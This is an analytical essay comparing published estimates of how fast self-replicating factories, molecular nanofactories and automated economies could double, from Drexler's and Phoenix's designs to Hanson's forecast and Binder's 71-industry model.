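By 1992 Drexler had replaced the floating replicator with a desktop factory. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, the factory consists of specialised devices, none of which can copy itself. Mills carry molecules on conveyor belts past a series of stations, each of which performs one fixed reaction, to make blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms then join the blocks, larger arms join the results, and so on through ten stages. A 1 kg factory would make 1 kg of product in about an hour, so it could copy itself in about that time if it could make all its own components. The summary at the front of *Nanosystems* makes a slightly weaker claim, that such systems could double capital in less than 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

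An hour per copy is slow compared with how fast the parts could work. One of Drexler's arms has about ten million atoms including its supports (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*), so at a million atoms a second it would handle its own mass in ten seconds. Mills might be far faster. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall (1999) first estimated 28 hours per copy for a system of robot arms, or 69 days for 60 generations. He then calculated that a mill with stations ten nanometres apart and a belt moving at 10 metres a second could, in a millisecond, make as many parts as it contains. That figure leaves out the time to join the parts, and the rate can't be sustained, because at 100 megajoules per kilogram of material it would take 100 billion watts for each kilogram of mill.

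Specialisation makes each device simpler as well as faster. A floating replicator has to carry its own computer, process its own chemicals and keep liquid out of its workspace while it releases a copy. Drexler did not explain how the simple assembler of 1992 would keep the liquid out. A replicator that lived off the natural environment would also have to digest whatever it found. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, thinks there is probably a fundamental trade-off between generality and speed. He notes that bacteria copy themselves quickly because other organisms supply their food, while lichens, which are closer to self-sufficient, grow slowly.

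The other reason was safety. *Engines of Creation* warned that replicators could escape and consume the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Drexler now regrets using the term, according to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022). In 2004 he and Phoenix argued that a factory does not need to move around, feed on natural materials or mutate. Drexler told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not arise by accident and that he is more confident in his analysis of factories than in his analysis of mobile assemblers.

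Giving up free-roaming replicators does not give up fast doubling. A factory that its owner can instruct to build another factory still multiplies.

### Phoenix's nanofactory and its power supply

Phoenix designed a complete factory in much more detail, leaving only the chemistry for others to work out. Each fabricator is a cube 200 nanometres wide and makes one block of its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Eight blocks join to make a block twice as wide, and this repeats until there are eight blocks about 5 cm wide. Moving the blocks takes only seconds, so the whole cycle takes about as long as one fabricator needs to make one block.

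He put this at three hours. Merkle's assembler would need 28 hours to assemble a billion atoms, mostly because it receives its instructions as slow pressure pulses through a fluid. Merkle thought the mechanism itself could run ten times faster. If it could run a hundred times faster, the cycle would take 15 minutes. Phoenix calls three hours "plausible, though not defensible".

The factory would weigh 9.4 kg and make 4 kg per cycle, so building its own weight would take about two and a half cycles, which he rounds up to three. It may need another cycle to replace blocks damaged by background radiation. In all, a copy would take 9 to 12 hours. Building a full-size factory from a single fabricator would take about 40 days if every intermediate design worked the first time.

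Those times assume that the electricity comes from outside the system. Phoenix allows 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, nearly 40 times the energy needed to make steel, so the factory draws almost 200 kilowatts and needs a flow of coolant containing tiny capsules of ice. If the power came from Binder's proposed solar film, at 40 watts per square metre, one factory would need about 4,600 square metres of film, weighing 460 kg. If the factory had to make the film as well as a copy of itself, it would need 15 days instead of 12 hours, and the combined system would double in about ten days.

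Faster fabricators would hardly help, because they would need proportionately more film, but lighter film or less energy per kilogram would help more. Drexler's factory gives off only 1.1 kilowatts of heat while making a kilogram in an hour, or 4 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 500 for Phoenix's. But both factories start from ready-made organic molecules, and the plants that purify those molecules would have to multiply too. The blogger selenite0 similarly expects Phoenix's basic design to work with a lot of supporting infrastructure, but doubts that it could duplicate itself so quickly.

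Works in Progress reports that the nanotechnology advocates J. Storrs Hall and Robert Freitas each estimated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every American building, road, vehicle and factory in a week. At Phoenix's figure for energy per kilogram, making even a billion tonnes in a week would take about 830 terawatts, 46 times world energy use. At 100 megajoules per kilogram it would still take nine times world use, and American buildings and roads weigh far more than a billion tonnes. Rebuilding everything in a week would therefore require extremely efficient chemistry or much lighter buildings.

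### Replicators that eat the biosphere

Freitas considered replicators that live off plants and animals, and so need no power plants or purified chemicals. If each copy took 100 seconds and every new component was put to work immediately, a single replicator and its copies could in theory consume the biosphere in about two hours. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might cut the copying time to one second, but he considers this probably unachievable because the machines would get too hot to work reliably. For example, a sensor ten nanometres wide would misread a small force 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 16% at 1,000 kelvin.

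Replicators carried by the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, though releasing them at many sites would shorten this to hours or minutes. Scarce elements are a greater obstacle. Some designs need so much sulfur that collecting it could lengthen the copying time up to 41-fold. Energy would be less of a problem at first, since the living matter on a square metre of land holds about ten times as much chemical energy as sunlight delivers there in a working day.

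Waste heat sets the strictest limit. Freitas assumes 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of replicators and calculates how long the last doubling must take to keep the Earth below a given temperature:

| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | Minimum time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming in his model) | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 100°C | 12 days |

Growth would be very fast until the replicators reached about 0.001% of the mass of the biosphere. After that, each of the last 17 doublings would have to take about twice as long as the one before to keep the temperature below 27°C. If the chemistry gave off a thousand times less heat, all the times in the table would be a thousand times shorter, but Freitas knows of no design that could achieve this.

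His times look too long, however, because they correspond to 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of the biosphere. By his own figures, there is only enough carbon for replicators weighing 23% as much, and only half of those would be made in the last doubling. That would reduce the heat about ninefold and shorten the 19 months to a little over two. Still, whatever the machines are made of, they cannot keep doubling within minutes on a planetary scale if making each kilogram releases 100 megajoules.

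### Smalley's fingers

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley raised two fundamental objections to molecular manufacturing in *Scientific American* in 2001, which Rintamaki (2024) summarises in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. The "fat fingers" problem is that there isn't enough room around a reaction site for the ten or so atoms needed to control the reaction. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would stick to the manipulator instead of detaching. If either problem applied to every reaction, mechanical assembly would be impossible at any speed.

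Drexler replied that his proposed arms have no such fingers. The arm carries one reactive molecule, and about three atoms at the tip are enough to hold and guide it. On stickiness, he cited experiments in which researchers had picked up and placed single atoms. A tool can release an atom if the atom binds more strongly to the workpiece.

Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but objected that they need water, which would limit the range of products by ruling out materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler answered that factory machinery would guide the molecules mechanically, without water. He also argued, in a passage from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that making moving parts a million times smaller makes them a million times more productive for their weight. By that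 rule, a plant that now produces its own weight in three months would do so in eight seconds. As with Feynman's sheds, faster work would need proportionately more power per kilogram of machinery.

Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the exchange, while nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed thought it had settled whether the technology is feasible. Drexler seems to have answered the general form of both objections. But placing a few kinds of atom on a few surfaces doesn't show that every step in building a factory has a reliable reaction.

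Drexler's proposal does not require machines that can make everything. He told Open Philanthropy that it involves no universal assembler, and *Nanosystems* concentrates on stiff, diamond-like materials. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, also expects only a limited range of materials to work. A narrow range would not slow replication if the factory could make all its own parts from those materials, but an economy would still need other industries to make whatever the factory couldn't.

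### Thermal motion and soft machines

The physicist Richard Jones objects to using biology as proof that the machines would work. In his book *Soft Machines*, he points out that molecules in a cell are floppy and sticky, and that the water around them constantly jostles them. Cells use this motion, for instance by relying on random collisions to bring matching molecules together. Cells are therefore good evidence that soft machines can work in water, but much weaker evidence that rigid gears and arms would work.

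The jostling matters because an arm that shakes too much will bond a molecule in the wrong place. For an arm that resists displacement with stiffness k, the typical displacement due to heat is

σ = √(k_B T / k),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer would shake by 0.2 nanometres, more than the whole distance. This is why Drexler's arms are short, thick and diamond-like. He claims error rates as low as one in a trillion, which would give a billion-atom copy one chance in a thousand of containing a misplaced atom. At one error in a million, each copy would contain about a thousand.

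Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems*, which devotes a chapter to positional uncertainty, answers Jones on this point, but he is less confident about friction. Researchers have since found more ways for nanoscale mechanical computers to lose energy than Drexler allowed for, and Rintamaki warns that losses in motors, gears and sensors could add up and prevent doubling within an hour. Jones also doubts that engineers could use soft, protein-like machines to build the first hard ones, which is the route Drexler favours. That objection concerns whether anyone could build the first factory, not how fast it would copy itself.

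### The 2006 review

At Congress's request, the US National Research Council included an independent assessment of molecular manufacturing in its 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme. According to Open Philanthropy, the review identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations. But it declined to rely on them, stating that the attainable reaction cycles, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended experiments to test the theoretical models. In an earlier report, Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy notes that the report dealt mainly with mobile assemblers, so its criticism may not apply to factories.

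The 2006 review undermines estimates of doubling time more than Smalley's objections do. Speed and efficiency determine the doubling time, and errors lengthen it whenever a factory has to discard its work. Even if a diamond-like factory is physically possible, no one has measured its speed, efficiency or error rate.

### What experiments have achieved

Researchers have placed single atoms since 1990, when Don Eigler's group at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 kelvin. Xenon hardly bonds to the metal, so this involved sliding atoms across a surface more than making or breaking chemical bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group removed single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put them back by mechanical force alone, at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki regards this as arguably one of the most important results in the field because it showed that Drexler's kind of mechanical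 assembly was possible. In 2016 another group stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of missing atoms on a surface.

These structures are flat. Building in three dimensions would require moving atoms up and down repeatedly. Studies from 2021 and 2023 examine ways of doing this, but Rintamaki doubts that either method would scale. A 2008 study set out a theoretical toolset for building diamond, and as of early 2024 he knew of no published experiments that had directly followed it up. Only the first of his five milestones had been reached: any mechanical synthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Chemists have made molecular motors by conventional synthesis, but none comes near the performance of Drexler's design, which would turn 48 billion times a minute.

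Biological and DNA-based methods are further along at building in three dimensions. DNA strands designed to stick together in particular places fold themselves into complicated shapes in minutes to days, and enormous numbers form at once. But the shapes do not make new strands, which researchers have to synthesise separately. Works in Progress reports a proposal to build a molecular 3D printer with a DNA frame and moving parts.

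Works in Progress also gives rates for making proteins. Counting about 15 atoms per amino acid, they compare with Drexler's assumption as follows:

| Process | Rate | Time for one device to place a billion atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's assembler | 1 million atoms a second | 17 minutes |
| Human ribosome | 2 amino acids a second | 1 year |
| Probe microscope | 10 atoms a second | 3 years |
| Laboratory protein synthesis | 1 amino acid every 2.5 minutes | 300 years |

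The microscope's speed is an illustrative figure from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and experiments that have to check each atom are slower. Bacterial ribosomes are faster than human ones. A bacterium can double in minutes because it has tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once, and the laboratory process also extends a vast number of chains at the same time. A slow device can therefore replicate quickly if it is small and can make others like it.

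The microscope fails that test by a huge margin. In the center's example it weighs 2 kg, as much as 10²⁶ carbon atoms. At ten atoms a second, it would take about 300 million billion years to place its own weight. The center's estimate is about 20 times as long, which doesn't follow from its figures. Matching Drexler's speed would shorten the time by a factor of 100,000. Shrinking the machine to a billion atoms would shorten it by a factor of 10¹⁷, but no one has built a programmable arm of that size that can make the parts for another.

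## Why published estimates range from weeks to years

Drexler's first molecular replicator would copy itself in 17 minutes. In Binder's main scenarios, the American electricity supply takes up to 4.3 years to double, even if consumption stays at today's level and there are no construction delays. Most of the spread comes from six choices: what people count, how much of the supply chain they include, whether they hold technology fixed, how much output the owners reinvest, which delays apply, and whether growth starts from today's economy or from a mature machine economy. The comparison also includes two well-known forecasts, Hanson's and the one in the scenario AI 2027.

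### Hanson's monthly doubling

Hanson's 2001 growth model gave a doubling time of 18 months. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts an economy that doubles about every month, run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems can be copied like any other software, so the supply of workers grows as fast as the supply of computers.

He bases the monthly figure partly on how much faster growth became in past eras:

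| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 1,000 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 67-fold |
| Next era, if the speed-up is again 67- to 250-fold | 3 to 12 weeks | |

This evidence is thin, because there have been only two speed-ups and the foraging figure depends on rough guesses about prehistoric populations. The estimate also depends on how fast the present era is growing. World output now doubles in about 23 years, and starting from that figure gives a future doubling time of five weeks to four months. Hanson's earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), used a considerably faster growth rate for industry and suggested a doubling time measured in days.

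The extrapolation doesn't model factories, energy or delays, so it can't show what would make a monthly doubling possible. In his 2001 model, with the other values unchanged, computer prices would have to halve every five weeks instead of every two years for the economy to double monthly.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, introduces robot factories after a fictional AI company has 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each working at 60 times human speed. It notes that car factories produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a robot economy run by superintelligent AI might also reproduce itself in under a year. Eventually that economy might double in weeks, as some plants and insects do.

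These figures are guesses based on analogies. A car factory's weight does not include the steel mills and power plants that supply it, and insects eat food they did not have to grow. A note in the scenario compares forecasting at this stage to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects less help from AI before that point. The new model forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not how fast factories can copy themselves, so the revision moves the expected start of a robot economy later but gives no reason to change its doubling time.

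### The estimates side by side

The table lists the figures from shortest to longest. Some are times per copy, which can differ somewhat from doubling times.

| Author and date | Figure | What doubles | Technology assumed | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | 17 minutes | A molecular replicator | Molecular manufacturing | One replicator in prepared chemicals |
| Drexler, 1992 | Under 2.8 hours | Molecular factories | Molecular manufacturing | A working factory |
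| Phoenix, 2003 | 9–12 hours per copy | A desktop factory | Molecular manufacturing | A working factory, with power and chemicals supplied |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Days or weeks | Robots | The limit of what is feasible | After a long run of growth |
| Binder, 2026 | 10 days to a month | A solar power system | Thin equipment that lasts a year | Steady growth |
| Hanson, 2016 | About a month | World output | Brain emulations | After the change to ems |
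| Feynman, 2024 | 5 weeks per copy | A small machine shop | Miniature machine tools run by AI | One shop, with castings and electronics supplied |
| Lackner and Wendt, 1995 | 3–6 months | A desert colony of robots | Robots that live off soil and sunlight | A working colony |
| Binder, 2026 | 4–8 months | The whole economy | The best present and past methods | A mature machine economy |
| Shulman, 2023 | Under a year, later months | Robots and factories | Mass production, then rapid improvement | Large-scale robot production |
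| AI 2027, 2025 | Under a year, later perhaps weeks | The robot economy | Designs by superintelligent AI | Working robot factories |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | About a year | Robots | Today's machines, directed by AI | Robots that can already replace workers |
| Binder, 2026 | 9 months to 1.2 years | The whole economy | Methods of 2017 | A mature machine economy |
| Hanson, 2001 | 18 months | Output | Steadily cheaper computers | Machines already do most work |
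| Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982 | 2 years per copy | A lunar factory | Designs of 1980 | One 100-tonne seed |
| Binder, 2026 | 2.4–4.3 years | Electricity output | Methods of 2017 | Today's US economy |

Binder's four estimates range from ten days to more than four years, but they do not contradict each other. That range is nearly as wide as the range across all estimates that leave out molecular machines.

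### One change at a time

The table compares the choices by starting with one of Binder's cases and changing one assumption in each row. The baseline in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is a mature economy that uses 2017 methods, pays for its robots and computers, runs its plants around the clock with normal downtime, reinvests everything and has no delays. It grows at 0.79 per year.

| Change to the baseline | Doubling time |
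|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months |
| Count robots, electricity or steel instead of the whole economy | 10.5 months |
| Include only the price of a robot, not the plants needed to make more of them | 1 month |
| Run every plant 168 hours a week | 6.6 months |
| Replace fossil fuels with solar power and batteries, at 2030 costs | 18 months |
| Reinvest half of output | 21 months |
| Reinvest a fifth of output | 4.4 years |
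| Add delays of 1.2 months for equipment and 6 months for structures | 13 months |
| Add delays of 6 months for equipment and 2 years for structures | 18 months |
| Start from today's economy and count electricity | 2.4 years for the first doubling |

The choice of what to count makes no difference to the doubling time in the baseline, because everything doubles together in steady growth, but it matters a great deal before growth becomes steady.

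Leaving out suppliers has the largest effect of any row. The one-month figure assumes that a $30,000 robot earns $30 an hour, and that anyone with enough money can buy more robots at the same price. Other fast estimates leave out the production of other inputs. Phoenix's factory gets electricity from outside, Feynman's shed gets castings, and Binder's solar system gets robots. Such figures can be correct for the part they describe and still be a poor guide to how fast an economy that has to make everything could double.

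Improving technology hardly affects the first doubling but makes later ones much faster. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology becomes twice as efficient every one to four years. If all capital improved that quickly and growth sped up in proportion, the first doubling would still take eight to ten months. After ten doublings, which would take three to five years in total, the economy would be doubling every six weeks to four months. But furnaces and power stations may well improve more slowly than robots, and the calculation leaves out delays.

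Delays have little effect in the table because the baseline economy grows slowly, but they would hold back a faster economy much more. Anyone who forecasts a doubling in weeks therefore has to explain how construction and commissioning would get faster, as well as why the machines would be more productive.

Low reinvestment could slow growth more than any of the physical changes in the table, but it can't explain the estimates of weeks, because it can only make growth slower than the baseline. Those estimates all leave out part of the supply chain, assume equipment nobody has built yet, or both. Hanson's estimate of a month depends on emulated brains and leaves out the supply chain entirely. For the whole supply chain, with methods industry has already used, Binder's fastest rate gives a doubling time of four and a half months.

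### The first doubling from today's economy

The starting point deserves more attention than the other choices because it separates how fast a machine economy could grow from how soon anyone would notice the growth. Binder studied the starting point with a simple model and then a detailed one.

In the simple model, the existing economy produces a constant output Y each year. Investors divert a fraction f of it into a fully automatic sector, which starts with no capital. That sector also reinvests whatever it makes, so its capital K grows at its own rate g on top of what comes in from outside:

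dK/dt = gK + fY.

With K = 0 at the start, the solution is

K = (fY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automatic sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, this happens when K = kY. Substituting and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f).

Take g = 0.59 per year, Binder's rate with delays and costlier resources. Let k be 3.1, the ratio for all American fixed assets, and let f be 13%. Then gk/f is 14.1, the logarithm of 15.1 is 2.71, and dividing by 0.59 gives 4.6 years. Other values give:

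| Share of output diverted (f) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.59 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 7.0 years | 4.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.7 years | 5.6 years |

At the middle growth rate, making the diverted share 130 times smaller increases the time required by less than a factor of three, so a small group of determined investors could start the process. The growth rate matters more, because halving it roughly doubles the time required once most of the growth comes from the automatic sector itself.

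The value of k is too high for this use because it includes houses and highways. A sector that needs $3.10 of capital for each dollar of yearly output (k = 3.1) can't grow faster than 1/3.1, or 0.32 per year, by reinvesting what it makes. To grow at 0.59 per year, it can't need more than $1.70. With k at 1.7, the first doubling takes 3.7 years instead of 4.6.

### The model with 71 industries

The simple model assumes that investors can turn any output into any kind of capital. Real capital is specialized, so a bakery can't produce lathes. Binder's detailed model therefore tracks capital separately in each of 71 industries, and each industry can produce any amount up to its installed capacity. Household consumption and foreign trade stay at current levels, and all remaining output goes into growth.

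A computer then searches for the investment plan that gets the economy growing fastest. The planner's ultimate goal hardly matters if the plan covers enough years. According to a result called the turnpike theorem, even someone who only wanted shoes should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to making shoes near the end.

Counted from the moment of full automation, the output of utilities, chiefly electricity, reaches these levels:

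| Output of utilities compared with today | Free labour, current hours | With robot and computing costs, current hours | With the same costs, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |
| Steady doubling time | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

The first doubling takes two to three times as long as it would at the steady rate. By the third doubling, electricity is growing at almost the steady rate. Paying for robots and computers adds only a few months, while running plants for longer saves almost two years.

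The delay comes from the current mix of US output. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, from 0.6% to 6.7%. For machinery's share to rise 16-fold, machinery output has to double four more times than total output does. If it doubled every six months and the rest of the economy did not grow, that alone would take two years.

Machine makers can grow quickly at first because they are small. They need only a modest share of the country's steel and construction, and they make most of what they need to expand. But doubling electricity production takes a great deal of equipment, because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital for what they produce. The economy first has to make the machines that will make that equipment.

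Tearing down what a machine economy doesn't need would hardly speed up its growth. When Binder let the planner demolish shops, offices and other surplus capital and reuse the parts, the first doubling came only a few months sooner, even if builders recovered an unrealistically large share of the value. People still use most existing capital, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. Asking households to put off buying cars and other durable goods made almost no difference, because these goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

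### What delays and savings add

Delays cost more in the transition than in steady growth. In the emergency-use case, Binder gives these times to the first doubling of electricity:

| Most that the economy may reinvest | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output not needed to keep consumption at today's level | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
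| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

A half-year construction delay adds about 1.7 years because the economy needs several rounds of building before it has enough power plants, and the delay applies to each round. New machine tools have to be running before they can make equipment for the next set of factories. The model probably exaggerates the effect a little because it starts with no projects under way, so no new capital arrives for the first six months. Real economies always have some factories and power plants partly built.

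Reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not speed up the first doubling, because machine makers and builders can't absorb the extra investment. Reinvesting 50% makes the first doubling almost as fast. The reinvestment rate matters more later. With a half-year delay, the second doubling takes 1.9 years if nothing limits reinvestment, 2.3 years at 50% and 3.2 years at 30%.

Consumption doesn't have to stay at today's level either. If it did, the reinvested share would pass 60% by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth, which Binder agrees no real economy would tolerate. If consumption started growing after one year, even a fairly fast rise would lengthen the first doubling only from 2.4 years to about 3.2, assuming no delays.

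For general readers, Binder sums up these results as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. He checks his robot numbers against Epoch AI's forecast for factories run by people. The comparison supports the early years of his model but not the later ones, when robots building robots bring the total to hundreds of millions.

The model's starting point is uncertain. Binder assumes that robots can do every job from the first day and that investors act at once. In an online discussion of scenarios with rapid robot growth, a commenter who had spent a lot of time in industrial settings thought the growth was far too fast. He argued that even folding sheet metal is hard for machine learning, and that permits, raw materials and logistics would add years before factories could build themselves. Those years would fall before the model's starting point or lengthen the first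 doubling, and would have little effect on the third or fourth.

The start could also be faster, because an investment boom before full automation might already have expanded the industries that make machinery and power equipment. Davidson and Hadshar go further and expect a stage in which AI directs human workers. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office staff moving into manual jobs, and round the result down to a tenfold rise in physical output. That would be more than three doublings before robots replaced human workers. A tenfold rise seems much too high for the industries that matter here, since a power plant that already runs 140 hours a week can't produce ten times as much just by giving its staff better instructions.

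Countries would also have different starting points. Binder's model does not let the United States import extra machine tools, though importing them is possible for any country that can buy from others, just not for the world as a whole. China and Germany make more machinery for their size than the United States does, so they would presumably need less time to reach the fastest-growing mix.

### Who would agree on the same assumptions

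*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites several earlier studies as consistent with a doubling time of about a year, including those by Hanson, by Trammell and Korinek, and by Davidson and Hadshar. Of these, only Davidson and Hadshar measured a similar quantity. Hanson's estimate of 18 months comes mostly from falling computer prices, and the models that Trammell and Korinek review are compatible with a doubling time of either one year or ten.

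Binder's estimate is close to Davidson and Hadshar's under the same assumptions. With today's operating hours, everything reinvested and no delays, Binder's tables give a doubling time of 1.2 years, and the factory figures that Davidson and Hadshar use give 1.6 to 1.8 years after depreciation. Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate is also about a year, but it relies on their expecting much more from AI management than Binder does.

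Feynman's estimate of five weeks is much shorter than Binder's of a year, but Feynman also started from about a year and got most of the reduction by shrinking the machinery. In his comment on Binder's series, he answers the objection that nobody wants tiny goods by proposing that the miniature economy multiply at its best size while a small part of it makes larger machines. He and Binder disagree about whether enough of industry can shrink. If steel mills, power lines and chip plants have to stay large, the time needed to build them would still limit how fast a miniature economy could double.

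Shulman would probably accept Binder's figure for technology that had stopped improving, since his own estimate of months depends on further progress. Jones and Tonetti forecast slow growth for decades. They disagree with Binder about when machines will do every task, if they ever do, but agree that growth would then be explosive.

Estimates would still differ if everyone shared the same assumptions about automation, saving and the starting point, partly because researchers disagree about how much AI management could achieve. Davidson and Hadshar think it could make growth two to four times as fast, while Binder expects only a modest gain. Binder uses data on output from all inputs together, which suit this question better than data on differences between individual workers.

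People also disagree about whether any industry is slow enough to hold back the rest. Chips are the main candidate, but djbinder and a reader of the series discussed them without resolving the question. Dollar averages can't settle it, so someone would have to track the lithography machines, their optics and the plants that make them through several doublings, as Binder has done for the materials in his solar system.

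Published estimates differ most on how far technology could shorten the doubling time. Binder's solar design, Davidson and Hadshar's comparison with fruit flies, and Drexler's factories give limits ranging from weeks to hours. Shared assumptions about today's economy would not narrow this range, because the remaining differences concern things nobody has yet built or tested: whether a plastic solar film would last a year outdoors, how quickly robots could make robots with the best possible methods, and whether molecular machines could work anywhere near the speeds Drexler calculated.
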